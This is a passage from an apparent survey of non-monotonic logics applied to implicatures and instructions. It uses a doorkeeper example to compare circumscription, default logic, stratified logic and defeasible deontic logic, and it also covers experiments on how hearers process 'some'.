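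Minimal models fail more seriously on free choice. If a guest minimises what he is permitted to take, "You may take tea or coffee" yields two minimal models, one in which he may take only tea and one in which he may take only coffee. He would conclude that the host allows only one of the drinks and has not told him which. Schulz has derived free choice from minimal models, but van Rooij and Schulz concede that the derivation depends on the disputed assumption that the host could relevantly have said "you may not take tea".

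### Switching the minimisation off

This method cannot handle the manager's milder remark, "I am not saying the others must stay out". The remark is compatible with all four situations in which Ana is to be admitted, so it does not change ⟦φ⟧. The minimal model is still the one in which only Ana is to be admitted, so the doorkeeper still turns Ben away. The manager wants the doorkeeper to stop minimising, but the doorkeeper cannot represent that as another premise about who is to be admitted.

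*Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework* (2022) considers one way out, which is to treat a sentence as ambiguous between its literal reading and one that excludes the alternatives. The manager's remark would then show the doorkeeper which reading she had in mind. The paper also has a probabilistic model in which hearers are unsure what question the speaker is addressing. In this model the implicature comes in degrees, and it is weak if hearers already thought its content very unlikely.

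Schulz and van Rooij make the order depend on what the questioner wants to know. If Ann asks who has a light and Bob answers "John", nobody infers that only John has one, because Ann needs just one light. This accounts for implicatures that the context cancels, provided the questioner's purpose is specified correctly. It doesn't account for remarks that explicitly suspend an implicature that the context otherwise supports.

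The switch fits better in their attempt to derive exhaustive interpretation from Grice's maxims. They split the minimisation into two assumptions about the speaker and write Kφ for "the speaker knows that φ".

1. The speaker has said everything relevant that she knows. Among the situations in which Kφ is true, the hearer keeps those in which she knows as little as possible about which things have P.
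2. The speaker is competent on the question. Among the situations left, the hearer keeps those in which she is as well informed about P as possible.

Suppose Bob answers "Mary" when Ann asks who passed. By the first step, Bob does not know that Peter passed, though Peter may have passed without Bob knowing. By the second step, Bob knows whether Peter passed, so he must know that Peter failed. For instructions, "knows" becomes something like "has decided". The doorkeeper first concludes only that the manager has not decided to let Ben in. Since he assumed earlier that she has decided about everybody, he then concludes that she has decided to keep Ben out.

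Schulz and van Rooij maximise competence only as far as the first step allows, because the hearer cannot assume full competence from the start. If Bob were fully competent, he would know which of John and Mary passed and should have said so instead of answering "John or Mary". Schulz and van Rooij prove that the two steps yield the same conclusions as circumscription for sentences without expressions such as "know" or "perhaps", when the context contains no prior information.

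Because the steps are separate, a speaker can suspend an implicature. When she adds "as far as I know", Schulz and van Rooij take her to cancel only the assumption of competence, so the hearer applies the first step and stops. Treating "I am not saying the others must stay out" the same way gives the right result that the doorkeeper has to ask about Ben.

He can treat some suspending remarks as ordinary premises. If the manager says "and perhaps escorted visitors", meaning that she hasn't decided about them, he adds the premise that she has not decided to keep Ben out. He can then no longer infer in the second step that she has decided about Ben, but he can still infer that she has decided about Cy. This works only for remarks about what she has decided. She may have decided about Ben without revealing it, in which case "I am not saying" is true but "I have not decided" is false.

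The derivation also has a gap, because its first step minimises what the speaker knows about who passed but not what she knows about who failed. If it minimised both, Ann would conclude that Bob has no idea how Peter did, and the second step would have nothing to strengthen. Schulz and van Rooij admit that they have no convincing reason for this asymmetry. The derivation therefore shows which assumptions produce the implicature but does not quite explain why hearers make them.

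### Equivalent sentences with different implicatures

Circumscription computes a sentence's implicatures only from the situations in which the sentence is true. Logically equivalent sentences are true in the same situations, so circumscription gives them the same implicatures. *Interpolation Theorems for Nonmonotonic Reasoning Systems* lists this among the formal properties of circumscription. Many logicians would consider it a virtue, but linguists call it the functionality problem.

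On the usual analysis, "three students" and "at least three students" are equivalent, so circumscription makes three the limit in both cases. But if the manager says "Admit three students", the doorkeeper will stop after the third, whereas if she says "Admit at least three students", he won't take three to be the limit. Switching off minimisation whenever somebody says "at least" would not solve the problem, because "Admit at least three students" still gives him no reason to admit a teacher.

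Schulz and van Rooij solve the problem with dynamic semantics, in which sentences introduce things that later sentences can refer to. "Admit three students" introduces a group of exactly three, whom the manager can then call "they". The doorkeeper now compares two situations only if "they" are the same people in both. Admitting anybody outside the group is superfluous, so the limit is three. "Admit at least three students" may introduce a group of four. If it does, the doorkeeper has to admit all four, and no comparable situation has fewer admissions, so a situation with four students admitted can be a minimal model. The teacher is outside the group under both instructions, so admitting the teacher is superfluous.

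*A Fine-Grained Global Analysis of Implicatures* reports that several other researchers, including Chierchia, think the mistake is instead to calculate implicatures for a whole sentence at once rather than for its parts. On either view, an encoder who has turned the manager's two instructions into the same formula has already lost information that the calculation needs.

### Wainer's abnormality predicate

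Wainer (2007), in *Modeling Generalized Implicatures Using Non-monotonic Logics*, builds the implicatures of a sentence from those of its parts. He too uses circumscription, but he writes the implicature into the sentence's logical form, together with a predicate for abnormal cases, and minimises abnormality. *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning* (2019) describes his use of circumscription, then models scalar implicatures with default rules instead.

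In this style the doorkeeper would add (¬B ∧ ¬Ab) → ¬A to the literal rule, where Ab means that the visitor's case is abnormal. He minimises Ab, lets A vary, and keeps the facts about badges and escorts fixed. At first nobody is abnormal, so Ben and Cy stay out. Once the manager has let escorted visitors in, only Ben has to count as abnormal. If the facts about badges could vary, the doorkeeper could avoid abnormal cases by supposing that escorted visitors have badges, which is the conclusion classical logic forced on him.

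In this encoding, the suspending remark "I am not saying the others must stay out" becomes ¬B → Ab, which makes everybody without a badge abnormal. The implicature no longer applies to Ben or Cy, and nothing follows about whether they may come in. The encoder can also avoid the functionality problem by giving "three" an abnormality clause that "at least three" lacks.

Van Rooij and Schulz object that this is not really in the spirit of Grice. They have a point, since whoever writes (¬B ∧ ¬Ab) → ¬A must already have understood what the manager implied. Circumscribing "is to be admitted", by contrast, derives the implicature from the literal rule. Still, being able to suspend an implicature may be worth the extra writing for someone who maintains a set of instructions.

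### When taking it back sounds wrong

A logic takes its premises as an unordered set, so the minimal models are the same whether the manager mentions badges or escorts first. In conversation, order matters. "Some of the couriers have arrived; in fact, all of them have" is a normal correction, but "All of the couriers have arrived; in fact, some of them have" is not.

Gazdar, in *Pragmatics* (1979), ordered the inferences that hearers draw from a sentence. They first add what the sentence entails to their picture of the conversation. They then add clausal implicatures, which arise when a speaker mentions a possibility without committing herself to it, followed by scalar implicatures, such as "not all" from "some", and finally presuppositions. At each stage they add only what is consistent with what they have already accepted. If the manager says "Some, if not all, of the couriers have passes",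 the words "if not all" give rise to the clausal implicature that all of them may have passes. Hearers add this first, and it blocks the scalar implicature that not all of them do. Schulz and van Rooij note that their two steps work similarly, since a weak conclusion about what the speaker knows limits the stronger one.

Gazdar's ordering works well within a sentence but less well across several. Marcu and Hirst (1995), in *A Uniform Treatment of Pragmatic Inferences in Simple and Complex Utterances*, object that in accounts like his, an inference that survives its own sentence can never be cancelled later. The doorkeeper would have recorded "Ben must stay out" as a settled fact before the manager spoke again, so her permission for escorted visitors could not cancel it.

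Their alternative, stratified logic, keeps inferences cancellable indefinitely but distinguishes those that speakers can cancel felicitously, that is, without sounding odd, from those that they cannot. Marcu (1994), in *A Formalism and an Algorithm for Computing Pragmatic Inferences and Detecting Infelicities*, and later Marcu and Hirst (1996), in *A formal and computational characterization of pragmatic infelicities*, give examples like these:

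| Utterance | Implied or presupposed | Attempt to cancel it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jane has three exams this term" | She has only three. | "in fact, she has four" | natural |
| "Give me that book" | Give it to me now. | "when you finish it" | natural |
| "John did not forget to lock the door" | He intended to lock it. | "He did not even intend to do it" | natural |
| "John forgot to lock the door" | He intended to lock it. | "but he did not intend to lock it" | odd |
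| "Ed went to the airport and flew to California" | He did so in that order. | "but he flew to California first" | odd |

According to Marcu and Hirst, neither classical entailment nor ordinary defaults can account for this pattern. If "and" entailed "and then", cancelling the order would be a contradiction, and people who did two things in the opposite order would not count as having done both. If the order were an ordinary default, any firm information to the contrary would override it without seeming odd.

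Stratified logic therefore marks each atomic statement as indefeasible, infelicitously defeasible or felicitously defeasible, and has three standards of consistency. An indefeasible denial of p is consistent with either defeasible version of p by the loosest standard, only with the felicitously defeasible version by the middle standard, and with neither by the strictest. An utterance is infelicitous if no model satisfies both it and the background knowledge by the middle standard. If a set of statements fails only the strictest standard, an inference has been cancelled acceptably. Marcu and Hirst implemented this as a Lisp program.

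In their account, cancelling the order implied by "and" is infelicitous if the first event makes the second possible, as going to the airport does for flying. "Unlock the gate and drive the van in, but drive the van in first" is therefore infelicitous, while "Water the plants and feed the cat, but feed the cat first" is acceptable.

The formalism also records overridden conclusions, which circumscription does not. When a speaker says that some of the boys went to the theatre and then that all of them did, the resulting model contains both "all went", marked as indefeasible, and "not all went", marked as overridden. A doorkeeper could use such a record to show that he had grounds for turning Ben away this morning, but not to show whether the manager had meant him to.

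Someone still has to assign the strengths by hand, and they are rather coarse. Marcu and Hirst call "Jane has three exams this term – in fact, twenty-four" infelicitous, yet they class quantity implicatures in general as felicitous to cancel. To allow a correction to four but not to twenty-four, they would need a further rule about how large a correction may be. The formalism also does not represent the order of the sentences. The program evaluates a set of utterances, so it gives the same verdict whether "some" comes before or after "all".

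### Did the implicature ever arise?

When the context rules an implicature out from the start, the hearer may draw it and then drop it, or may never draw it. In *Presumptive Meanings* (2000), Levinson defended the first view, holding that expressions such as "some" trigger their implicatures quickly and automatically, by the rule of thumb that what isn't said isn't so. If somebody asks whether there is any evidence against the suspects and hears that some of their identity documents are forgeries, it hardly matters whether all of them are. On Levinson's view, the hearer still infers "not all" and then cancels it as irrelevant. Relevance theorists such as Sperber and Wilson think that hearers draw the inference only when the context calls for it, and that drawing it takes effort.

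If hearers draw the implicature automatically, they should slow down when they have to cancel it, but if they draw it only on demand, they should slow down when they draw it.

In *Some utterances are underinformative*, Bott and Noveck (2004) tested this with sentences like "Some elephants are mammals", which are true if "some" means "some or all" and false if it means "some but not all". According to the summary in *Scalar implicatures*, French speakers took longer to answer when they read "some" as "some but not all", whether the experimenters had told them how to read it or let them choose. They gave more literal answers when they had less time to respond. Levinson's view predicts the opposite.

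Breheny, Katsos and Williams (2006), in *Are generalised scalar implicatures generated by default?*, measured reading times for phrases such as "some of his relatives" in short texts. In some texts it mattered whether John was going to host all of his relatives, and in others it did not. People read the phrase more slowly where it mattered, so the delay again came with the implicature. A later phrase, "the rest", referred to the relatives John was not hosting. Huang and Snedeker (2018) point out in *Some inferences still take time* that these are the people the implicature leaves out, so "the rest" is easier to understand if the reader has already inferred that they exist. People read "the rest" more slowly where the context had not supported the implicature, which suggests that they had not drawn it earlier.

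Huang and Snedeker also tracked people's eyes as they listened. After hearing "some", people looked equally often at a character with part of a set of objects and at one with the whole set. They began to prefer the character with part of the set only about 800 milliseconds after the word started. They were faster with "all", "two" and "three". This difference is hard to explain with the circumscription account, which derives the upper limits of "some" and "three" in the same way, but we would expect it if a number word such as "three" literally means "exactly three".

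Other evidence is less favourable to relevance theory. Politzer-Ahles and Fiorentino (2013), in *The Realization of Scalar Inferences*, also measured reading times in contexts that did or did not favour "not all". They found that context affected whether people drew the inference, as relevance theorists predict, but found no evidence that drawing it took extra time. Schwarz, Bill and Romoli, in *Reluctant Acceptance of the Literal Truth*, describe the eye-tracking evidence as mixed. The slow answers in Bott and Noveck's experiment may also have another cause. *Scalar implicatures* reports suggestions that "some but not all" is harder to process than "some", however people arrive at that meaning.

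The strong form of Levinson's view looks unlikely. Dupuy, Van der Henst and colleagues (2016), in *Context in Generalized Conversational Implicatures*, report general agreement that scalar implicatures depend on context. But when hearers end up without an implicature, it may have arisen and then been cancelled, or it may never have arisen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics*, there is not enough evidence to decide between these possibilities. Circumscription is compatible with both, because it specifies which conclusions hearers end up with, not how they reach them.

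In these reading experiments, the context that favours or blocks the implicature comes before the critical sentence, so readers may never draw the implicature in the blocking context, rather than draw it and then cancel it. In the manager's case, the implicature was clearly drawn first, because Ben had already spent most of an hour on the pavement when she added her permission for escorted visitors.

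## Default logic: rules that apply unless something known blocks them

Default logic attaches an assumption to each rule, whereas circumscription compares whole situations and keeps the smallest. In default logic, the doorkeeper can write "admit a visitor who has a badge, unless I know something that rules it out". Reiter proposed this logic in *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979) for reasoning with incomplete information, and regarded its conclusions as beliefs that later observations may overturn. A journal published the paper in 1980, alongside McCarthy's *Circumscription* and a paper by McDermott and Doyle. According to Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński, these three papers did most to make non-monotonic reasoning a separate field.

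### Defaults and extensions

A default has the form

α : β₁, …, βₙ / γ

Here α is the prerequisite, β₁ to βₙ are the justifications and γ is the conclusion. Someone who has derived α may conclude γ if each justification is consistent with what he accepts. The doorkeeper therefore needs grounds for the prerequisite, but he can rely on a justification as long as he has no grounds for denying it. A default theory is a pair (W, D), where W contains the known facts and D contains the defaults.

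What the doorkeeper accepts includes the conclusions of other defaults, so he cannot tell whether one default applies until he knows which others do. Reiter's definition deals with this circularity by testing a complete set of beliefs all at once. As *Reiter's logic for default reasoning* sets it out, Γ(S) is, for any set of sentences S, the smallest set G that meets three conditions (Γ is now an operation on sets, not a set of premises):

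1. G contains W.
2. G contains everything that follows from G in classical logic.
3. For every default in D, if α is in G and none of ¬β₁, …, ¬βₙ is in S, then γ is in G.

A set X is an extension of the theory if X = Γ(X), which makes X a fixed point of Γ. The third condition looks for the prerequisite in G, the set under construction, but checks the justifications against S, the set we started with. One can also build an extension up in stages, but *Reiter's logic for default reasoning* notes that the definition of the stages refers to the finished extension. Either way we have to guess first and then check:

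1. Choose some of the defaults. Let X contain W, the conclusions of those defaults, and everything that follows from these together.
2. Strike out every default that has a justification whose negation is in X.
3. Start again from W alone. Apply the remaining defaults whenever you have derived their prerequisites, ignoring their justifications, until nothing new follows.
4. If you end up with exactly X, it is an extension. If not, the guess was wrong.

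Trying every combination of defaults finds every extension. This is impractical with as many as fifty defaults, but there are better methods.

### Ana, Ben and Cy

The doorkeeper writes the manager's instruction and its implicature as two defaults:

- the badge rule, B : A / A
- the no-badge rule, ¬B : ¬A / ¬A

Defaults like these, whose only justification is their conclusion, are called normal. The doorkeeper knows only that Ana has a badge, so W = {B}, and he has four guesses to check.

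| Rules he guesses will apply | What the guess adds to B | Rules he strikes out | What he gets starting from B | Extension? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | nothing | neither | B, A | no |
| badge rule | A | no-badge rule | B, A | yes |
| no-badge rule | ¬A | badge rule | B | no |
| both | A and ¬A | both | B | no |

The only extension contains A, so Ana goes in. For Cy, W = {¬B, ¬E}, and the same procedure gives one extension, containing ¬A. Before the manager mentions escorts, Ben's case has the same result as Cy's.

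When she says "Admit escorted visitors too", the doorkeeper adds the escort rule, E : A / A. For Ben, W = {¬B, E}. If the doorkeeper guesses that the escort rule applies, X contains A, so he strikes out the no-badge rule, and the escort rule gives him A again. If he guesses that the no-badge rule applies, X contains ¬A, so he strikes out the escort rule and gets ¬A again. Both guesses pass, so Ben's case has two extensions.

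This already improves on classical logic, in which the same instructions entailed that Cy owned the building. No extension contains both A and ¬A, so nothing absurd follows. The doorkeeper also no longer derives that every escorted visitor has a badge, because a default can be used only to infer its conclusion from its prerequisite.

But he still has to decide what to do about Ben. A sceptical conclusion holds in every extension, and a credulous conclusion holds in at least one.

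| Visitor | Known facts | Extensions | Sceptical conclusion | Credulous conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | B | one, with A | admit | admit |
| Ben | ¬B, E | one with A, one with ¬A | none | admit; keep out |
| Cy | ¬B, ¬E | one, with ¬A | keep out | keep out |

A sceptical doorkeeper has no instruction about Ben and must ask. A credulous one may adopt either extension, and could justify turning Ben away as well as letting him in. Neither has understood the manager, who plainly wants Ben let in. Like Rescher and Manor's method, the defaults don't record that the manager stated the escort rule and the doorkeeper only inferred the no-badge rule.

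The doorkeeper could record the difference by putting what the manager says into W and only what she implies into D. With E → A in W, A follows from the facts about Ben, which blocks the no-badge rule and leaves one extension, in which he goes in. This handles contradicting cancellation, but it allows no exceptions to her literal rules, so a fire alarm would produce a contradiction again. Oddly, it also lets the doorkeeper conclude that a visitor without a badge has no escort, even if he hasn't checked. The no-badge rule gives him ¬A, and with E → A, ¬A implies ¬E.

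### An exception as a justification

To allow for fires, the doorkeeper keeps the manager's rules as defaults and adds a fire rule, F : ¬A / ¬A. If the badge rule is still B : A / A, Ana's case during an alarm has two extensions, like Ben's. He therefore changes the badge rule to

B : A ∧ ¬F / A

This default is semi-normal, meaning that its justification entails its conclusion but can be stronger. If he doesn't know whether an alarm is ringing, W = {B}. Nothing he accepts contradicts A ∧ ¬F, so the rule applies and Ana goes in. Once he knows the alarm is ringing, W = {B, F}, which contradicts ¬F and blocks the rule. The fire rule then gives ¬A, and there is only one extension.

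Unlike the classical rule (B ∧ ¬F) → A, this default doesn't require him to rule out an alarm first, even if more exceptions are added to its justification. He also doesn't have to believe that there is no fire, because the extension for W = {B} contains neither F nor ¬F.

However, only a known alarm blocks the rule. If the alarm is ringing where the doorkeeper can't hear it, he will let Ana in and will have applied the rule correctly.

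In *Know your exceptions*, Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz define an exception as an individual "justifiably excluded from a generalisation, without causing a contradiction". Like McCarthy, they note that a list of exceptions is bound to miss some, and that qualifying a rule with "unless something interferes" may leave it with no content.

A semi-normal default can avoid both problems. Let P again mean that something prevents admission, and let the badge rule be B : A ∧ ¬P / A, with F → P among the facts. The doorkeeper can later add the fact that gas leaks prevent admission without changing the rule. "Nothing prevents admission" is no longer an empty premise, because he checks whether it is consistent with his beliefs, and that check has a definite result.

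Default logic does not distinguish between a rule that never covered a case and a rule that covered it until something more important overrode it. With "No vehicles in the park", a truck on a pedestal is an example of the first and an ambulance is an example of the second, but either can block the rule through its justification. The extension does not show that the rule would otherwise have applied to the ambulance, so it gives no basis for the driver's remaining duties.

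### Switching a rule off

Suppose the manager says only, "I am not saying the others must stay out." The doorkeeper should then draw no conclusion about whether Cy may come in, but the no-badge rule ¬B : ¬A / ¬A makes this impossible. Cy has no badge, so the rule applies unless the extension contains A, which is the only thing that can block it. If the rule applies, the extension contains ¬A. Every extension therefore settles whether Cy may come in, whatever facts the doorkeeper adds about him.

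He could add a rule in the other direction, ¬B : A / A. Cy's case would then have two extensions and no sceptical conclusion, so a sceptical doorkeeper would behave correctly. But the manager never gave a rule for admitting people without badges, and a credulous doorkeeper could use the added rule to let everybody in.

The better solution is an extra atom that names the rule. Let R mean that the no-badge rule is in force for the visitor in question, and change the rule to

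¬B : ¬A ∧ R / ¬A

Unless someone says otherwise, R is consistent with what the doorkeeper accepts, so the rule still keeps Cy out. The manager's remark becomes ¬R, which blocks the rule without implying anything about A. Wainer's abnormality predicate served the same purpose in circumscription. If the manager had said only that she was not excluding escorted visitors, her remark would be E → ¬R, and Cy would still have to stay out.

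The same atom resolves Ben's case. "Admit escorted visitors too" becomes the escort rule together with E → ¬R. The no-badge rule no longer applies to Ben, the escort rule lets him in, and there is only one extension. Because the escort rule is still a default, its justification can mention fires as well. On this encoding, a contradicting cancellation is a suspending cancellation plus a new rule. Giving the escort rule priority over the no-badge rule would also get Ben in, but it would not help with the milder remark, which supplies no competing rule.

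The encoder must either include R in the rule in advance or rewrite the rule when the manager speaks. Since speakers can usually withdraw implicatures, it seems sensible to give every rule that encodes one its own atom from the start.

### No extension, or the wrong one

Default logic has well-known weaknesses, which inspired several variants that Beirlaen and Straßer (2016) cover in *ESSLLI Tutorial*. One weakness is that a theory may have no extension. The simplest example has no facts and the single default : p / ¬p, whose empty prerequisite always holds. If we guess that the default does not apply, p is consistent with the guess, so the default applies and gives ¬p. If we guess that it does apply, ¬p is in X, so we have to strike out the default, and then nothing is left to derive ¬p.

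Nobody would write that rule on purpose, but sensible instructions can have the same effect together. Suppose the doorkeeper has these three:

- Open the front door, unless the side door is open.
- Open the side door, unless the back door is open.
- Open the back door, unless the front door is open.

Let p, q and r mean that the front, side and back doors, respectively, are to be open. The instructions become : p ∧ ¬q / p, : q ∧ ¬r / q and : r ∧ ¬p / r. If he guesses that only the front door is to be open, nothing blocks the rule for the side door, so he has to open that too. If he guesses both the front and side doors, the side door blocks the rule for the front door, so no rule requires the front door to be open. If he guesses all three doors, every rule is blocked, so none requires a door to be open. If he guesses none, no rule is blocked, so he has to open all three. The remaining guesses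 fail by symmetry.

This also affects conclusions that have nothing to do with doors. An extension has to cover the whole theory, so if the doorkeeper puts all his rules in one theory, he no longer has an extension for Ana's case either. A sceptical conclusion is one that holds in every extension. Since there are now no extensions, every statement trivially meets that condition, including the statement that Cy owns the building.

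Reiter proved that theories with only normal defaults always have an extension. The door rules, like the badge rule with its fire exception, are semi-normal. Semi-normal defaults let the doorkeeper encode exceptions, but a theory that contains them may have no extension.

*A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) uses the same three formulas, without the door story, to illustrate Łukaszewicz's revised definition, the modified extension. To build a modified extension, we record the justifications we have relied on and apply a default only if its conclusion contradicts none of them. Once the doorkeeper has opened the front door on the assumption that the side door is shut, he may not open the side door. The example therefore has three modified extensions, each with one door open. Every default theory with consistent facts has at least one modified extension.

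The drawback is that some rules go unapplied without good reason. When only the front door is open, the back door is shut, so the instruction to open the side door should apply by its own terms, but it doesn't. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the person encoding the rules wants. A doorkeeper needs some answer, but whoever wrote the instructions would probably prefer to find out that they are circular.

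**Unintended extensions.** Some extensions may not be what the author meant. Ben's original two extensions are one example. Another arises if the manager adds that visitors with expired badges must stay out. An expired badge is still a badge, so both rules apply to a visitor who has one, and there may be one extension in which the visitor is let in and another in which the visitor is kept out. *On the Comparison of Theories* (Poole, 1985) proposes preferring the more specific explanation in cases where defaults produce two answers and we prefer one of them. That works here, because everyone with an expired badge has a badge but not vice versa. It doesn't help with Ben, because neither having an escort nor having no badge is a special case of the other.

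**Reasoning by cases.** Suppose a colleague says that Dee has either a badge or an escort, but can't remember which. A human doorkeeper would let Dee in, because either one entitles her to enter. But a doorkeeper who follows only default logic can derive neither B nor E from W = {B ∨ E}. He therefore lacks the prerequisites of both the badge rule and the escort rule, so neither rule applies and he reaches no conclusion about Dee.

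He can get the right answer by moving each prerequisite into the conclusion. The badge rule becomes : (B → A) / (B → A), and he rewrites the others in the same way. He can now apply the new badge and escort rules together, and A follows from B → A, E → A and B ∨ E. But these conclusions are ordinary classical conditionals, so they bring back the problem that defaults had removed. If an escorted visitor arrives and the doorkeeper hasn't looked for a badge, all three rewritten rules are consistent with E. He derives A from E → A and then B from ¬B → ¬A, so he again concludes from two instructions that an escorted visitor must have a badge.

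This looks like a real choice rather than a slip in the definitions. The doorkeeper can't reason by cases if rules work only forwards from established facts. He can if they work as conditionals, but then he can also reason backwards through them. Instructions are mostly safer when they work only forwards, because the fact that a visitor isn't allowed in is poor evidence about what is in her pocket.

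### Scalar implicatures as defaults that need a licence

Walker (1996), in *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference*, argues that scalar implicatures have all the logical properties of normal defaults, and so can be written as defaults. For example, we conclude from "Kim ate some of the cookies" that Kim didn't eat all of them, but only if this is consistent with what else we know.

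Walker also gives an example in which earlier words are meant to cancel the implicature: "Kim didn't eat all of the cookies. She ate some of them." This is less convincing, because the first sentence already states what "some" would have implicated, so the default would apply without contradiction and nothing would need to be cancelled.

In Walker's view, scalar implicatures differ from ordinary defaults in that features of the context have to license them. The account of licensing comes from Julia Hirschberg's 1985 work. An ordering of alternatives has to be salient to both speaker and hearer, and the speaker has to affirm something when the ordering offers a higher or different alternative. The hearer may then infer that the speaker does not believe the unaffirmed alternative, either because she thinks it is false or because she doesn't know whether it is true. The ordering need not be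 logical, as it is with "some" and "all". For example, "a dog" and "a stove" can be alternatives if the conversation is about what a couple can afford.

Default logic can handle this if we put the licence in the prerequisite. Let L mean that the manager is contrasting visitors who have badges with those who don't. The no-badge rule becomes L ∧ ¬B : ¬A ∧ R / ¬A. If the doorkeeper has just asked her what to do with visitors who have a badge, he has no grounds for L, so the rule never applies and there is no implicature to cancel. If he has grounds for L, the rule applies until she says something that implies ¬R. He needs evidence that the implicature arose, but he can assume that nobody has cancelled it. If implicatures arose automatically, as Levinson thought, we could leave L out. The evidence against him is a reason to keep it, but default logic gives us no way to decide when L holds.

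Walker focuses on a case that ordinary defaults get wrong. One person says, "There's a man in the garage", and another replies, "There's something in the garage." The reply follows from the first remark but rejects it by implicating that the thing in the garage is not a man. If the hearer had already accepted the first remark as a fact, that fact would contradict the implicature and block the default, and the rejection would go unnoticed.

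Walker grades beliefs by the evidence for them. A speaker's assertion starts as a hypothesis about what both sides accept, and it remains one until the other person has had a chance to respond. A conclusion drawn by default is stronger than a hypothesis, and one with explicit linguistic evidence is stronger still. The implicature of the reply is a default conclusion, so it defeats the original assertion.

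The same thing can happen when people agree on instructions. If the manager proposes, "Let's admit visitors and couriers", and the head of security replies, "Let's admit visitors", the reply rejects the proposal to admit couriers. An encoder who immediately added the manager's proposal to W would miss this rejection. Walker thinks the account covers proposals as well as assertions, but found no natural example of somebody rejecting a proposal by implicature. The evidence is limited in general. It includes 31 rejections from 55 conversations on a radio programme about personal finance, and Walker classified these rejections without an independent check.

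A shorter reply can also accept what came before. If one person says that Sue's house is on Chestnut Street and the other repeats "on Chestnut Street", the repetition signals acceptance. According to Walker, this is because the second speaker has repeated the part that the first one stressed, whereas someone who rejects a remark leaves that part out or replaces it. Intonation helps listeners tell the difference, but the doorkeeper's written instructions have no intonation.

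### Defaults for obligations and permissions

So far, the letter A has meant "is to be admitted", which leaves the obligation implicit. Piazza and Sabatini make it explicit. They write norms in the same form as defaults, B : C / D, where B is the condition, C a constraint and D what ought to be or may be the case. In one of their examples, from Plato's *Republic*, one ought to return what one has borrowed, but perhaps not a weapon whose owner has since gone mad.

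They then keep facts, obligations and permissions in separate sets, and derive them in this order:

1. Ordinary defaults extend the known facts to a modified extension. For example, the doorkeeper may assume that a badge is genuine.
2. Obligations apply if their conditions hold in that extension or follow from other obligations. An obligation does not apply if the obligations he has accepted contradict its constraint.
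3. Permissions work in the same way, and every obligation also counts as a permission.

This lets the doorkeeper represent violations. Let I mean that a visitor is inside the building. If Cy slips past the desk, I is a fact about him and ¬I is an obligation. There is no contradiction because they are in different sets. With a single set of sentences, the doorkeeper would need one letter for being inside and another for being allowed inside, and the logic would not connect the two.

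The paper's main contribution is a proof system that does not require guessing an extension. In an ordinary sequent calculus, each line of a proof is a claim that a conclusion follows from some premises. Piazza and Sabatini attach two lists to each line, one of sentences that must follow from what the reasoner accepts and one of sentences that must not. Using a default adds its prerequisite to the first list and the negations of its justifications to the second. The condition in an "unless" clause also goes on the second list. In their example, a man who prays ought to wear tefillin (small leather boxes containing verses of scripture) unless it is nighttime, so "it is nighttime" is added to that list.

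A derivation counts as a proof only if every line passes the check against its lists. Otherwise they call it a paraproof. Take Ben's case with the three original defaults:

| Conclusion about Ben | Must follow | Must not follow | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬A, by the no-badge rule | ¬B | A | proof |
| A, by the escort rule | E | ¬A | proof |
| A ∧ ¬A, by combining them | ¬B, E | A, ¬A | paraproof |

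The last line fails because the check takes into account the conclusions of all the defaults used in the derivation. Those conclusions are A and ¬A here, so both sentences on the second list follow.

Piazza and Sabatini show that a conclusion has a proof exactly when it belongs to at least one modified extension. The doorkeeper therefore has to check only the defaults used in the derivation, because adding other defaults can enlarge a modified extension or create new ones but never destroys one. Checking only those defaults would be unreliable with Reiter's extensions, since the rule for the front door causes no trouble on its own, but the three door rules together have no extension. Reiter had already given a complete proof method for normal defaults, which do not have this problem. The new system also covers semi-normal defaults, though only by adopting Łukaszewicz's definition of an extension.

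The lists also record what the doorkeeper assumed. If he admitted Ana by the rule B : A ∧ ¬F / A, the second list contains ¬(A ∧ ¬F). When the alarm rings, he can add F to the premises. Then ¬(A ∧ ¬F) follows, so his old derivation is no longer a proof. Similar checks restrict the paper's version of cautious monotony. This principle fails in Reiter's logic, where storing a conclusion as a fact can change what else follows.

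The system rejects reasoning by cases for much the same reason as Reiter's. If the doorkeeper derives A from B and again from E, and then combines the two derivations to cover Dee, the first list contains both B and E, but he knows only B ∨ E, and neither follows from that.

A larger limitation is that the proofs establish only credulous conclusions. Piazza and Sabatini consider this necessary for norms, because a sceptical reasoner would discard obligations too early. That is reasonable for listing the obligations that might apply. But new norms never destroy a modified extension, so the manager cannot remove "Ben ought to stay out" just by adding a norm that he ought to be let in. Unless she also adds a fact or constraint that blocks the old norm, the doorkeeper can prove both that Ben ought to come in and that he ought to stay out.

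## Defeasible deontic logic: obligations that can be defeated

Defeasible logic, which the philosopher Donald Nute devised, would not let the doorkeeper prove two opposite duties about Ben. If two rules with opposite conclusions both apply and nobody has said which is stronger, neither conclusion follows. If somebody has, only the stronger rule's conclusion follows.

Deontic logic deals with obligation, prohibition and permission. From here on, A means only that the doorkeeper admits the visitor. OA means that he ought to, and PA that he may. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, so O¬A means that he ought not to admit the visitor. OA does not imply A, because people don't always do what they ought to. Logicians long treated permission as the absence of a prohibition, so that PA meant the same as ¬O¬A, but doorkeepers sometimes need to distinguish the two.

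### How a defeasible proof works

A theory in Nute's logic has five ingredients, which Maher, in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, illustrates with birds:

| Ingredient | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | | Tweety is an emu. |
| Strict rule | → | Emus are birds. |
| Defeasible rule | ⇒ | Birds typically fly. |
| Defeater | ⇝ | A heavy animal might not be able to fly. |
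| Superiority relation | > | The rule that animals with broken wings don't fly is superior to the rule that birds fly. |

A defeater can only prevent a conclusion. The fact that an animal is heavy doesn't prove that it can't fly, but it stops us from concluding that it can merely because it is a bird.

Whatever follows from facts and strict rules alone follows as in classical logic. For anything else we need a defeasible proof. Writing ∼q for the opposite of q, we can prove q defeasibly if three conditions hold:

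1. Some strict or defeasible rule for q applies, which means that we have proved everything in its "if" part.
2. Facts and strict rules alone do not prove ∼q.
3. Every rule for ∼q, including defeaters, either fails or loses. It fails if we have shown that something in its "if" part is unprovable. It loses if a strict or defeasible rule for q applies and is superior to it.

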